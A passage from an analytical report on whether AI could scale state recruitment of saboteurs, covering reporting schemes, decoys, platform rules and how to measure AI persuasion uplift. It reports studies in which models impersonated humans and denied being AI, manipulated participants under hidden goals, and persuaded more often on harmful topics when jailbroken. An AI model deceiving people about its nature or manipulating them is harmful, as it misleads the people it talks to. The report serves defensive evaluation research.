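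The time handlers have for conversation limits recruitment most when they must deceive someone thoroughly. The telephone fraudsters who persuaded Russians to attack enlistment offices sometimes spent days on one person. Ukraine now reports similar deception of its own citizens. In 2025, callers working for Russia began posing as Ukrainian security officers and asking pensioners, mostly over 70, to track soldiers or leave packages under cars, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). After his arrest, one military pensioner could not believe that he had not been working for his own country. Software that could deceive people this convincingly by phone would remove the limit on handlers' time.

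For much of the Russian campaign in Europe, however, the capacity to talk to strangers doesn't seem to be the main limit on recruitment. Many of the recruits in ICCT's data came through friends, former comrades, fellow prisoners and criminal networks. A gang can provide many people at once. In October 2026 Turkey detained 85 gang members linked to a Russian-ordered arson attack on a Starlink station in Poland, The Insider reported.

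The timing of incidents suggests the same thing. The Insider reports that IISS identified three waves since late 2024, with just over half of the incidents in the first wave in Germany and the largest share of those in the second in Poland. A shortage of people to answer messages would more likely keep the number of incidents low and steady. IISS thinks the Kremlin probably sets the campaign's priorities, and a Kremlin decision to concentrate on one country would explain a wave better than a shortage would. So would a single productive network, or a batch of cases that investigators happened to solve together.

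The premise that models can converse well enough is better supported. They can sustain a week of friendly chat and answer adverts in any language, and making a cash offer takes less conversational skill than that. They are much worse at telling whether a candidate is genuine. A handler who accepts everyone will get more apparent recruits, but an unknown number of them will be cheats or police.

### Intermediaries and materials

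Attacking a single target can take many people, as it did at a Lithuanian company that made military equipment for Ukraine. In September 2024, a network run by the GRU tried twice to set fires there, according to ICCT. Two men with Spanish citizenship made the first attempt. A Russian and a Belarusian travelled from Spain for the second and failed to ignite the equipment. The network also included a Cuban sent to assess the damage and a Colombian intermediary in Spain. A chatbot could have sent some of the intermediary's messages, but people would still have had to travel to the site and inspect the damage, and the equipment would still have failed to ignite.

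Vandalism and simple arson have few such limits. ICCT reports that Telegram channels with Russian backing offered people in Britain £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques. Anyone near a target could try, and the channels needed no courier or workshop. If automation increases sabotage, it will probably increase this kind first.

IISS sees a trend towards semi-skilled recruits using explosives, which automated recruitment would not necessarily continue. These recruits need training or supplies, and handlers have more reason to choose people they know are competent. Automating conversations with thousands of strangers would therefore help little with this part of the campaign.

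A model might also help recruit intermediaries, which would do more for a handler than finding another arsonist because one productive intermediary can bring in several recruits. But intermediaries are useful because they know people and places, and people with those connections are rarer than people willing to spray graffiti. They also expect commission and can disobey, as Dylan Earl did if the account of his reduced fee is right.

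### Low success rates, deniability and control

A method that usually fails can still be worth using if little is lost when it fails, as with Kannik's "trash fishing". According to Marta Tuul, a spokesperson for Estonia's security police cited in UNITED24 Media's *Telegram Bot Allegedly Recruits Pro-Russian Supporters in Europe for Espionage and Sabotage*, the main aim is to create fear and chaos, and even a failed operation can do that. On this view, more attempts would matter even if the number of completed acts stayed the same.

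The fear created by sabotage has so far gained Russia little. The Insider reports that IISS found sabotage had neither significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine nor led European governments to abandon Kyiv, while European defence spending rose by about 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Some attempts also provoke a response. Lawless and Burrows (2026) report in *British officials warn UK firms aiding Ukraine to brace for Russian sabotage* that Estonia decided to close all its border crossings with Russia from 1 December 2026 after the authorities disrupted a planned attack on a drone maker.

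The tightest limit on sabotage may therefore be the number of attacks a sponsor wants. Henry Wilkinson of the risk firm Dragonfly told Cole that there are growing signs of lethal intent, or at least of a probability that an incident will kill someone. NATO has never defined when hybrid attacks add up to an armed attack, and Wilkinson thinks Russia probably doesn't know how far it can go either. If each arson attack had a 1 percent chance of killing someone, the 14 attacks IISS counted in a year would carry a 13 percent chance of at least one death, and 140 attacks would carry a chance of about 75 percent. A sponsor who wants to stay below the threshold for retaliation therefore has a reason not to use every recruit that software can find.

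That restraint depends on how much retaliation would hurt Russia. *The Danger of Standing Still* (Burchell, 2026) argues that Europe must go beyond resilience and find ways to penalize Russia. If Europe succeeded, Moscow would want fewer attacks however cheap recruitment became. Cheaper recruitment is more dangerous if Moscow expects no consequences.

States also want deniability, and they usually give up some control to get it. Each middleman makes an order harder to trace but can misunderstand it or act too early. ICCT notes that recruits who travel in for a job and leave at once are less likely to be caught, though they may know little about the place they attack. Software seems to avoid this trade-off, because an officer could direct many recruits without a middleman and without ever speaking to them.

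Automating recruitment on a large scale would make it harder for a state to deny involvement, although a state that wants to frighten people may not mind being suspected. Automation removes the middleman between the state and the crime, and every conversation leaves a copy on the phone of the person contacted. A state can easily disown a few vague messages, but several thousand similar ones give investigators a pattern. If the model runs on a company's service, the company's logs may also reveal who was using it.

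### Whether defenders can keep pace

More incidents take up more of the security services' time, which Wilkinson says also raises the risk that they miss something. Some countries cope better than others. According to Dragonfly's figures in Cole, the Baltic states had 100 incidents between January 2022 and August 2026 and made 89 arrests. Germany, France and the UK together had 210 incidents but made only 69 arrests. Finland and Bulgaria had 24 incidents each and made no arrests. These figures don't show what share of incidents were solved, since one incident can lead to several arrests and drone, ship and cyber incidents led to none. Dragonfly thinks the gap also reflects how actively the authorities pursue suspects, so some countries could probably improve.

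It is hard to tell whether such efforts prevent sabotage. When the recorded number of attacks fell in early 2025, Small Wars Journal described the West's response as probably part of the reason, but acknowledged that this was difficult to prove. Some of the decline was later found to be due to cases that had not yet become public.

Automation would give defenders more to investigate, but also more warning. In the recruitment funnel, reports of approaches rise with the number of people contacted, even if the number of acts of sabotage doesn't. How much this helps defenders depends on whether people report approaches and whether anyone has time to read the reports.

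### Reporting schemes

Ukraine has the best-documented scheme for collecting reports of recruitment attempts. In December 2024 its security service, the SBU, opened a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB Agent", where people can describe the crime someone asked them to commit and its target. It received more than 500 reports within days, and officers checked each one, according to dev.ua. The total had passed 5,000 by April 2025, according to the Euromaidan Press article *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*, and 18,000 by February 2026, according to LB.ua.

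That is about 1,300 reports a month in both periods. The figures count only reported approaches, so the steady rate could mean that approaches haven't become more common, or that they have and people report a smaller share of them.

Euromaidan Press credits the chatbot with helping to detain more than 600 people over 18 months, but the chatbot had existed for only about four of those months. The Security Service of Ukraine offers a better measure of prevention. It says that in 2026 it and the police solved 249 of the more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism it recorded, and prevented 84. Solving a case after a fire may still stop the same person from setting another. These are a wartime agency's own figures, and they don't show how many of the 84 preventions began with a report.

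If reports continued at the earlier rate, there were about 12 to 50 for each recorded act, depending on how much of 2026 the count covers. The funnel's figure of ten reports per act may therefore be too low for a country that actively asks for reports.

A few days after a school session about recruitment, a student in Ukraine's Ternopil region told a police officer that somebody had tried to recruit her. Her report prevented a crime and led to the handler's identification, Olena Semykina, an adviser to the head of the SBU, told LB.ua. But most reports probably lead only to a disposable account.

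The scheme has weak points. Fake copies of the official chatbot have appeared on Telegram, according to UNN's *Burn" the FSB agent" effectively*, so a person trying to report a Russian approach could report it to the Russians instead. The pensioner who thought he was working for the SBU would have seen nothing to report. Officers also have to check each report, so a large number of automated approaches could overwhelm them. A model could help them group similar reports, which is easier than judging whether a stranger is sincere.

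Fear of prosecution may be a bigger obstacle to coming forward. A good time for recruits to do so is after the first small task and before the more serious ones, but by then they may already have broken the law. Semykina has warned that anyone who agrees to work for a foreign service risks up to 15 years or life in prison. That threat could stop people from accepting, but also stop those who have accepted from confessing. Davidi, an expert quoted by JNS on Iranian recruitment in Israel, wants people to be able to report contact with foreign handlers without fear of prosecution. It would be difficult to decide how much a recruit could have done and still qualify for that protection.

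### Warnings to recruits and targets

Israel's experience suggests that recruitment attempts can grow much faster than known cases. Iran's attempts rose by 400 percent in 2024 and again in 2025, according to figures from the Shin Bet security agency in The Jerusalem Post. Taken literally, that is a 25-fold increase in two years. But the agency exposed just over 30 espionage-related cases in roughly two and a half years, Israel Hayom (2025) reports. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many recruits went undetected, and Shin Bet also says it thwarted 120 incidents in 2025.

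When thousands of Israelis received a text message from Iranian intelligence, the National Cyber Directorate told them to ignore it, block the sender and mark it as spam. This keeps people from talking to recruiters, but yields less intelligence than Ukraine's request that people report such messages. Ignoring a mass text makes sense when the authorities already have a copy. A message tailored to one person is more valuable to investigators, and AI models may make such messages more common.

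Most of the Israelis involved knew they were cooperating with Iran, according to Israel Hayom, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning that the friendly stranger might be Iranian. They might have paid more attention to evidence about what happens to recruits. Ukrainian officials tell schoolchildren about two teenagers, aged 15 and 17, who were carrying a bomb in Ivano-Frankivsk when their handler detonated it remotely. One died and the other lost both legs. The story makes a promise of easy money less credible, whether a person or a machine makes it.

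Britain has directed its warnings at the potential targets of sabotage. Lawless and Burrows report that in November 2026, part of MI5 and the Ministry of Defence told firms supporting Ukraine's armed forces to strengthen security at their sites, reduce their online presence and teach staff to recognise suspicious activity. In the funnel, better site security reduces the share of recruits who complete the act, and it works equally well whether they were recruited by a chatbot, a cousin or a gang.

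### Decoy accounts

A decoy is someone who pretends to be a willing recruit, as OCCRP's reporter did with "Privet Bot". Handlers have difficulty telling decoys from real recruits. Suppose defenders add 36 decoys to the replies in the funnel and all appear to accept. The handler then has 40 apparent recruits, of whom four are real. With materials for only four and no way of telling them apart, the handler would equip an average of 0.4 real recruits, and the expected number of acts would fall from one to 0.1. If the job needs no materials, the four real recruits can go ahead anyway, so the decoys are useful mainly for gathering information.

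Undercover conversation is slow when people do it by hand. Researchers built the system in *Victim as a Service* (2025) because talking to scammers manually takes too long to collect much data. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated another system, which over five months used a ChatGPT-based model to write to 2,638 email addresses connected with scams. Of these, 48.7 percent answered, and about half of the rest were no longer active. The resulting conversations lasted 13 messages on average. The disclosure rate, which measures how often scammers gave away information such as bank account details, was about 32 percent.

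This was not fully autonomous, because a person reviewed each message for safety, though for most of the period the operators sent the model's messages unedited. Handlers also pay their recruits, so they don't have to reveal an account to receive money, as scammers do. A decoy recruit might still learn what kinds of targets interest a handler, or which accounts send the payments.

Siadati and colleagues cite the need to protect privacy and avoid entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. Entrapment would be a serious problem if police posted fake sabotage jobs to see who applied, but it is a smaller one when a handler proposes arson to a police decoy. Police also cannot let a decoy commit a dangerous crime to stay credible, so the deception usually has to end early.

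### Platform duties and AI disclosure

Recruiters depend on platforms to reach people, and European law already gives the authorities a way to act. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to provide channels for reporting illegal content. After OCCRP published its investigation, Telegram blocked Grey Zone and several smaller channels that had promoted "Privet Bot", but only for app users with EU phone numbers. The channels stayed available on the web version. According to UNITED24 Media, Telegram said that no EU authority had reported the channels through its contact points under the act, and that such a report would have led to faster removal. The act is most useful against public adverts, because its main duties for platforms do not cover private chats.

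Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The article exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, which could include police decoys, but not systems that the public uses to report crimes.

A hostile intelligence service will not obey this rule. The rule could still help if AI companies built disclosure firmly into the models the service uses, since people seem less willing to follow an order from a machine. But when Gressel and colleagues tested models from the major vendors in 2025, they readily impersonated humans and denied being AI, even when explicitly prompted to disclose it. Later models may do better, but someone running an open-weight model can remove any such safeguard. If the rule leads every lawful chatbot to announce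 itself, people may also assume that a correspondent who doesn't must be human.

### A ban on first contact by AI agents

Kenneth Yeo (2026), in *When AI Agents Recruit*, proposes a much broader rule, under which governments and technology companies would stop AI agents from making first contact with people, "whether for malicious or benign purposes". He also wants to bar agents from running invented personas on the open web, have platforms link accounts to real people, and have developers prevent their agents from opening social media accounts or sending unsolicited messages. Yeo, a researcher in Singapore, is writing about extremist groups, and says there is no evidence yet that they use chatbots for radicalisation in an organised way.

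A platform could ban agents from writing to strangers instead of trying to judge their intent, which is hard because the opening messages of a recruitment attempt look harmless. The ban would be most useful against targeted approaches, such as an agent that befriends employees at a particular factory.

A rule against agents making the first contact would do much less about adverts, because someone who answers a job listing makes that contact themselves. "Privet Bot" could have run on a language model without breaking such a rule, provided a person posted the adverts. The rule also wouldn't affect the gang members, friends and former soldiers who supply other recruits.

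Yeo does not weigh the harm to legitimate uses, which could be large. An agent could no longer email a plumber for a quote, ask a shop whether it had a part in stock or write to a possible supplier on behalf of a small business. People who find writing or phoning difficult because of a disability would lose a useful assistant. The scam-baiting system that Siadati and colleagues evaluated would break the rule too, because it wrote to the scammers first. Linking every account to a real person would also endanger dissidents and informants who hide their names from the same intelligence services.

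A narrower rule could let agents contact strangers, such as a plumber, if they disclosed that they were AI and named the person or company responsible, with limits on volume and an exception for authorised investigations. An undisclosed agent would break the rule with its first message, so a platform could remove it without proving that it was recruiting anyone. The platform would still have to detect it, and an agent that sends a few ordinary messages a day from an ordinary account is hard to distinguish from a person.

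## How to measure what AI adds to recruitment

Whether a defence against automated recruitment is worthwhile depends on how much AI helps recruiters. The experiments on profiling, trust and persuasion don't measure this directly, because none compares AI with everything a recruiter could do without it.

### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the best means available without it. To measure it, researchers have to compare two groups that have the same candidates, task, budget and time, and differ only in whether they can use AI.

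Gausen, who works at the AI Security Institute (a British government body that evaluates advanced AI), uses a looser test in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. She counts an AI system as having influence when it convinces someone to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. But a human recruiter might have convinced the same person, so an AI system can have a lot of influence while giving its operator no uplift.

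Developers choose different baselines. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures extra harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Both baselines are suitable for measuring what AI in general has changed. A government worried about one new model also needs to know what that model adds beyond the open-weight models that anyone can already run.

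A recruiter without AI could use a fixed script, such as a menu of prepared answers, or employ people to hold the conversations. Suppose 1,000 people answer an advert and the recruiter asks each of them to do a harmless task. The numbers in the table are invented. Staff cost $15 an hour, human operators spend ten minutes on each candidate, and a person supervising the model spends one minute.

| Method | Staff hours | Total cost | People who do the task | Cost per success |
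|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 1 | $15 | 20 | $0.75 |
| Language model with a supervisor | 17 | $300 | 60 | $5 |
| Human operators | 167 | $2,500 | 80 | $31 |

The model gets fewer people to act than human operators do, but each success costs about a sixth as much. It gets three times as many successes as the script, though each costs more. Replacing the script with the model adds 40 successes at about $7 each, and replacing the model with human operators adds another 20 at $110 each. A recruiter with an endless supply of applicants would keep the script and buy more adverts, whereas one with few candidates might pay for human operators. No single figure can therefore show how much AI helps, so an evaluation should report the success rate, the cost per success and the staff hours separately.

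A study should also measure how many conversations one operator can run at once before the success rate falls. It should count how many people report the approach, since a method that doubles compliance but triples reports may be worse for the recruiter.

The phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues shows how much the measured uplift depends on the baseline. Their automated emails were far more successful than an ordinary scam email but only matched the experts' email, so the uplift in success rate was large against the first and zero against the second. The labour saving depends just as much on the baseline. It was 92 percent compared with working by hand, because researching a person and writing a tailored email took about 34 minutes by hand and under three minutes when a person corrected the AI tool's work.

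But the experts in the experiment sent one email to their whole group. If it took ten minutes to write, about as long as a tailored email took by hand, that is roughly 24 seconds per recipient, whereas checking each AI-written email took a minute. Supervised AI therefore saved no labour compared with a good mass email for this small group of similar people, although it probably would with a larger and more varied audience.

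### Tests of manipulation on people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion about a public policy, a choice between two investments or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read cards arguing for one side. The others chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them. The model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of this group and not to deceive the other half.

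Everyone then had two chances to act. One cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser. The other was to donate their bonus, invest it or spend it on a trial of the supplement.

There were six behavioural outcomes, two in each of three subjects. The AI beat the cards on only two of them, signing the petition and investing the bonus. It did better at changing beliefs, though in the health study, people who talked to the model when it had no manipulative instructions were less likely than people who read the cards to become surer of their view.

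Ordering the model to manipulate people changed its language much more than its results. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic with the order and 8.8 percent without it, but the two versions were equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts is therefore a poor way to estimate what a model can get people to do, and training it to avoid them may not make it less effective.

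These studies compare talking to an AI with reading, so they don't measure what AI adds over a human recruiter. They also show that a weak baseline can make a model look more effective. The health cards, which the researchers presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually convincing, and that may partly explain why the model looked least effective on health. Results from India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on British volunteers might not reliably predict how people in Poland or Ukraine would respond.

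Researchers at the AI Security Institute have used much stronger human baselines. Their work covers nearly 100,000 participants, according to Gausen, and several of the researchers worked on the petition and debating experiments. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with persuaders ranging from online workers paid £12 an hour to professional canvassers paid £140 an hour. They also estimated each persuader's ability separately, which matters because a recruiter could try to hire only the best. None of the 275 people did better than the AI when it wrote at its full length and speed.

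Everyone in these experiments was paid to take part in a conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is uncertain to what extent people would hold such long, fact-filled conversations voluntarily. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the choice of strategy mattered fairly little and suggested that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle. A test of recruitment should therefore count everyone who is sent a first message, including those who ignore it.

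### Tests in which one model persuades another

Testing on people is slow and expensive, so developers have also had models try to manipulate other models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports two such games. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays somebody who has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o realising that this is the aim.

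GPT-4.5 won 72 percent of its MakeMeSay games and obtained a payment in 57 percent of its 1,000 MakeMePay conversations. Another OpenAI system, deep research, collected more money overall in MakeMePay because GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only a few dollars. So even within one game, which model ranks as most manipulative depends on whether success means the number of payments or the total amount.

The money was imaginary and the victim was a model, so neither percentage measures how many people would pay. OpenAI said at the time that it was reconsidering how it assesses persuasion, because real influence operations often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a short game leaves out.

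A different kind of test measures whether a model will try to persuade at all. Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, had models argue with simulated targets while another model judged whether they were trying to persuade. Many models frequently tried to persuade on harmful topics such as radicalisation, and did so more often when the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Willingness matters when a recruiter depends on a company's service, but it is a poor measure of the uplift available to a state running an open-weight model, because the state can train the model not to refuse.

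A simulated target is safe and cheap, and researchers can run it thousands of times, but it may not behave like a person. When Akbulut and colleagues added synthetic conversations to their policy study, the rate of manipulative tactics was higher in those conversations than in the real ones, probably because simulated participants interact differently. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) combines a simulated target with an experiment on people, so the researchers can check the simulation against human behavior. Without such a check, researchers can use simulated targets to find out what a model attempts and where it makes mistakes, but not to estimate how many people would comply.

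### What the developers' safety frameworks cover

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The beta version of OpenAI's framework listed persuasion as one of four categories to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

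OpenAI gave two main reasons for removing persuasion from its framework. The framework now covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and the company judged that persuasion did not fit. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

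OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Automated recruitment of saboteurs might count as new, because OpenAI includes harms that were previously impossible at that scale or cost. It would almost certainly not count as severe, because a hundred warehouse fires would be a serious problem for a government but would not come close to causing thousands of deaths. Leaving recruitment out is therefore consistent with OpenAI's criteria, but it means that OpenAI's framework does not require the company to test for recruitment before releasing a model.

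OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. This document covers lower levels of harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the older framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks. "Harmful manipulation" is one of the new document's four categories, but the examples concern elections and public opinion, and it is the only category without graded risk levels. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring did catch the consultancy emails and the romance scam, but OpenAI cannot monitor an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer.

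Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company sets alert thresholds below this level to give itself time to respond. It also introduced a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, which covers weapons and misaligned AI but not manipulation. A model that helped a state recruit a few dozen arsonists a year would probably fall below Google's threshold too. Google DeepMind likewise calls the threshold exploratory.

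### An evaluation for each stage

A government institute that wanted to fill this gap could measure most of the recruitment cycle without asking anyone to break the law.

| Stage | Who takes part | What to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting and assessment | Volunteers who agree to a search of their public accounts | Correct facts, wrong identities, predictions of who will accept a harmless job | A person with a search engine |
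| Development | Volunteers who agree to chat with strangers | Continued contact and trust after several weeks | Novice and experienced human operators |
| Request | Volunteers who receive an offer | Completion of a harmless task | Fixed script and human operators |
| Handling | Simulated recruits | Serious errors and hours of supervision | Human managers |

For spotting and assessment, researchers can check each line of a profile with the volunteer it describes. The volunteers should include people who are hard to find and some who have prepared a false identity, because existing tests have mostly used people who weren't hiding. Researchers can't ethically test who would commit arson, but they could have the model predict which volunteers will accept an odd but harmless paid job, then offer the job to everyone. The offers to those the model rejected would show how many willing candidates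 it missed.

Trust questionnaires are a weak measure of development on their own. It is more informative to record whether participants still reply after four weeks and whether they have checked their partner's story. People who drop out should count as failures, since a recruiter would have lost them. The week-long study by Gressel and colleagues is a good starting point, but only 22 people finished it, and the human operators were novices.

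Researchers could use the request stage to settle whether conversation matters once money is on offer, which earlier experiments left open. They could randomly assign people to a curt offer or a long conversation, and to low or high pay. If higher pay raised compliance and the long conversation didn't, then an AI system's conversational skill would add little to recruiting people who want money. If conversation helped only when the pay was low, AI might mostly save the sponsor money.

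Evaluators could test handling by having an AI manage simulated workers who run harmless errands but miss deadlines, ask for more money and sometimes submit false proof. The average error rate could mislead, because giving one worker's details to another once might damage an operation more than forgetting a hundred messages. Evaluators should therefore grade errors by their consequences. They should also repeat the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 workers, because the case for automation depends on how the AI performs as the number of workers grows.

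Multiplying the results from separate stages is not a safe way to estimate the result of the whole recruitment process. People who have answered a strange advert and chatted for a month are unusual, and may respond to a request quite differently from volunteers who first met the recruiter that day. At least one experiment should therefore follow the same people from the advert to a harmless job.

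### How far a harmless task predicts a crime

A proxy task is a harmless task that stands in for a harmful one, and its results matter only to the extent that the two are related. Existing proxies don't even predict one another well. In the petition experiments, models that changed more opinions did not collect more signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that how much people said afterwards they had learned correlated closely with the change in their opinions (0.87) but not with whether they signed (−0.15).

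The AI also had less effect on some actions that demanded more. In the first petition experiment, it raised the share of people who kept a donation with the campaign by 11.3 percentage points, almost as much as it raised signing. But it raised the share of their own bonus that people gave away by only 4.9 points, and it had little effect on the tedious clicking task. These outcomes are measured on different scales, so the comparison is rough. If the effect does shrink as actions demand more, extrapolating from petitions to arson would greatly overstate what AI can do.

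Researchers could test this by giving different groups increasingly uncomfortable tasks. One group might receive an ordinary errand, another the same errand without any explanation, and a third a chance to cheat slightly for money, as in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Researchers would then compare how well AI and human operators recruit people for each task. If any AI advantage disappeared as the tasks became less comfortable, there would be little reason to expect one in recruiting arsonists. If the advantage stayed the same or grew, concern about crimes would be more reasonable, though still a guess.

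Proxies work better for unwitting recruits, because someone who carries a parcel as a favour thinks the task is harmless, and a harmless delivery in an experiment looks much the same to a participant. But participants in a university study may assume that somebody has checked the parcel, which probably makes them more willing to carry it than they would be on the street. Akbulut and colleagues also barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they could not find out that the charities were invented, whereas a real candidate can look up an employer or ask a friend.

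Studies also err in the other direction, because research volunteers rarely have urgent debts and a payment of a few dollars is a weak substitute for the sums that handlers promise.

For these reasons, a proxy cannot show what percentage of people would commit sabotage. It is better for ranking methods, for example by testing whether a model gets as many people to run an odd errand as a trained operator does. Police records could help connect such rankings to real cases, because seized phones show how long handlers spent on each recruit and how much they said before the person agreed. If most real recruits agreed after a few short messages, an experiment based on weeks of friendly conversation would test a different process from the one that recruited them.

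### How many people a test needs

Suppose that 5 percent of people do the proxy task for a human operator, and researchers want to know whether AI raises this to 10 percent. By convention, they would accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase if it is real (the power). The number of people needed in each group is

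n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

where p is the compliance rate without AI, q is the rate with AI, and m is the average of the two. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen significance level and power. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, the top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives 435 people per group.

| Compliance without AI | Compliance with AI | People per group |
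|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 294 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Rarer behaviours require larger studies. If one person in 1,000 would agree to something, detecting that AI had doubled the rate would take around 47,000 people split between two groups, more than four times as many as in all of Google DeepMind's studies combined. This is another reason to use proxy tasks that a reasonable number of people will accept.

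A test with four groups (a script, human operators, AI alone and supervised AI) would need 1,740 people at 435 per group, and even that may be too few. The human-operator group would have to be larger because people who talk to the same operator tend to have similar results. If each operator handled 20 people whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, that group would need about 850 people, almost twice as many, and more than 40 operators.

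A study needs fewer participants if it tests each person several times. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), 120 people each completed twelve tasks in varied order, some with a manipulative AI and some with a neutral one. But anyone who notices a trick in the third task may be wary for the remaining nine. A recruit would usually meet the trick only once, so testing each AI on a separate group is a better model of recruitment.

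Small studies are especially bad at showing that AI makes no difference. Heiding and colleagues planned their study to detect large effects, with about 25 people in each group. With groups that small, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 35 percentage points between AI and the human experts, so the identical click rates don't prove that the two were equally good. With 435 people per group and 5 percent compliance in both, researchers could rule out an increase of more than about three percentage points, but an increase of three points would still raise compliance by more than half.

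### Consent and debriefing

Telling participants exactly what a deception experiment involves before it starts can ruin it. Heiding and colleagues told volunteers that they would receive targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks. A university ethics board reviewed the plan, and participants received a full explanation afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues ended their studies with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants understood which parts were invented. The quiz is a sensible precaution because someone who skips the explanation could still believe that a fictitious supplement is real.

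Tests of recruitment need stronger protection because they would last longer and involve a closer relationship. Volunteers could agree in advance that researchers will withhold some details until the end, including who or what they are talking to. They should be able to leave at any time without losing their pay, and to withdraw their data once they know the truth. Some people become sad when a long conversation with an AI companion ends, so a person should explain the test to volunteers afterwards and check on them again a few weeks later.

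Everyone affected by a study has to consent to it. A proxy task that involves photographing a real building or calling a real office affects people who never agreed to take part, and it might be useful practice for reconnaissance. A delivery between two rooms that the researchers control avoids both problems.

Ethical limits will also bias the results. An ethics board would probably exclude children, people in serious debt and people in a mental health crisis, yet they may be among the easiest for a recruiter to persuade. Some of Russia's known recruits in Europe were minors. A study without them may therefore understate the risk to these groups, and no ethically acceptable experiment can remove that uncertainty.

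### Which results to withhold

Much of what makes an evaluation convincing would also help a recruiter. Heiding and colleagues published their design and click rates but withheld the final prompt that produced the emails. Researchers studying recruitment can similarly publish the number of participants, the baselines, the average effects and the margin of error, but they should withhold the prompts, the wording of successful messages, any model they have tuned for the purpose, and the traits that predicted who would comply. They should be equally cautious about listing the errors an AI handler makes most often, because an operator could use the list to fix them.

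Outsiders can't check test results that are kept secret, and developers have an interest in reassuring ones. OpenAI allows itself to redact published test results for safety reasons or to protect intellectual property. Google DeepMind aims to give governments details of its tests if a model crosses a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. For tests of recruitment, it would be better to share the full results with a few independent evaluators, whatever the outcome. If they saw only alarming results, they couldn't tell whether a reassuring one came from a good test or a weak one.

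### Findings that would change the level of concern

Evaluators should decide which results would worry them before they see any, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. The most worrying result would be that an AI system got people to complete as many tasks as experienced operators did, with a small fraction of the staff time, when nobody had paid those people to keep talking. It would be more worrying still if the advantage persisted as the tasks became more burdensome or slightly dishonest, or if the system managed hundreds of simulated workers without a serious error. Whether an open-weight model could do the same would also matter a great deal, because neither refusals nor monitoring would then prevent its use for recruitment.

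Concern about AI should fall if a fixed script and a cash offer worked as well as the AI. States could still recruit saboteurs, but restricting AI would do little to stop them. Concern should also fall if AI lost its advantage once people had to take a small risk, if people reported AI approaches much more often than human ones, or if supervisors had to step in so often that the system saved little work.

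A higher score in a game against another model, a larger shift in political opinions or a greater tendency to use manipulative language would each show that a model had changed. These results should barely alter estimates of what AI adds to recruitment, though, because studies have found that such measures can rise without a corresponding change in what people do. Evidence from an actual case could outweigh all of them. If police seized a handler's computer and found software that had recruited people by itself, investigators could use its records to count how many people it had contacted, how many had agreed and how often a person had intervened, all of which experiments can only approximate.
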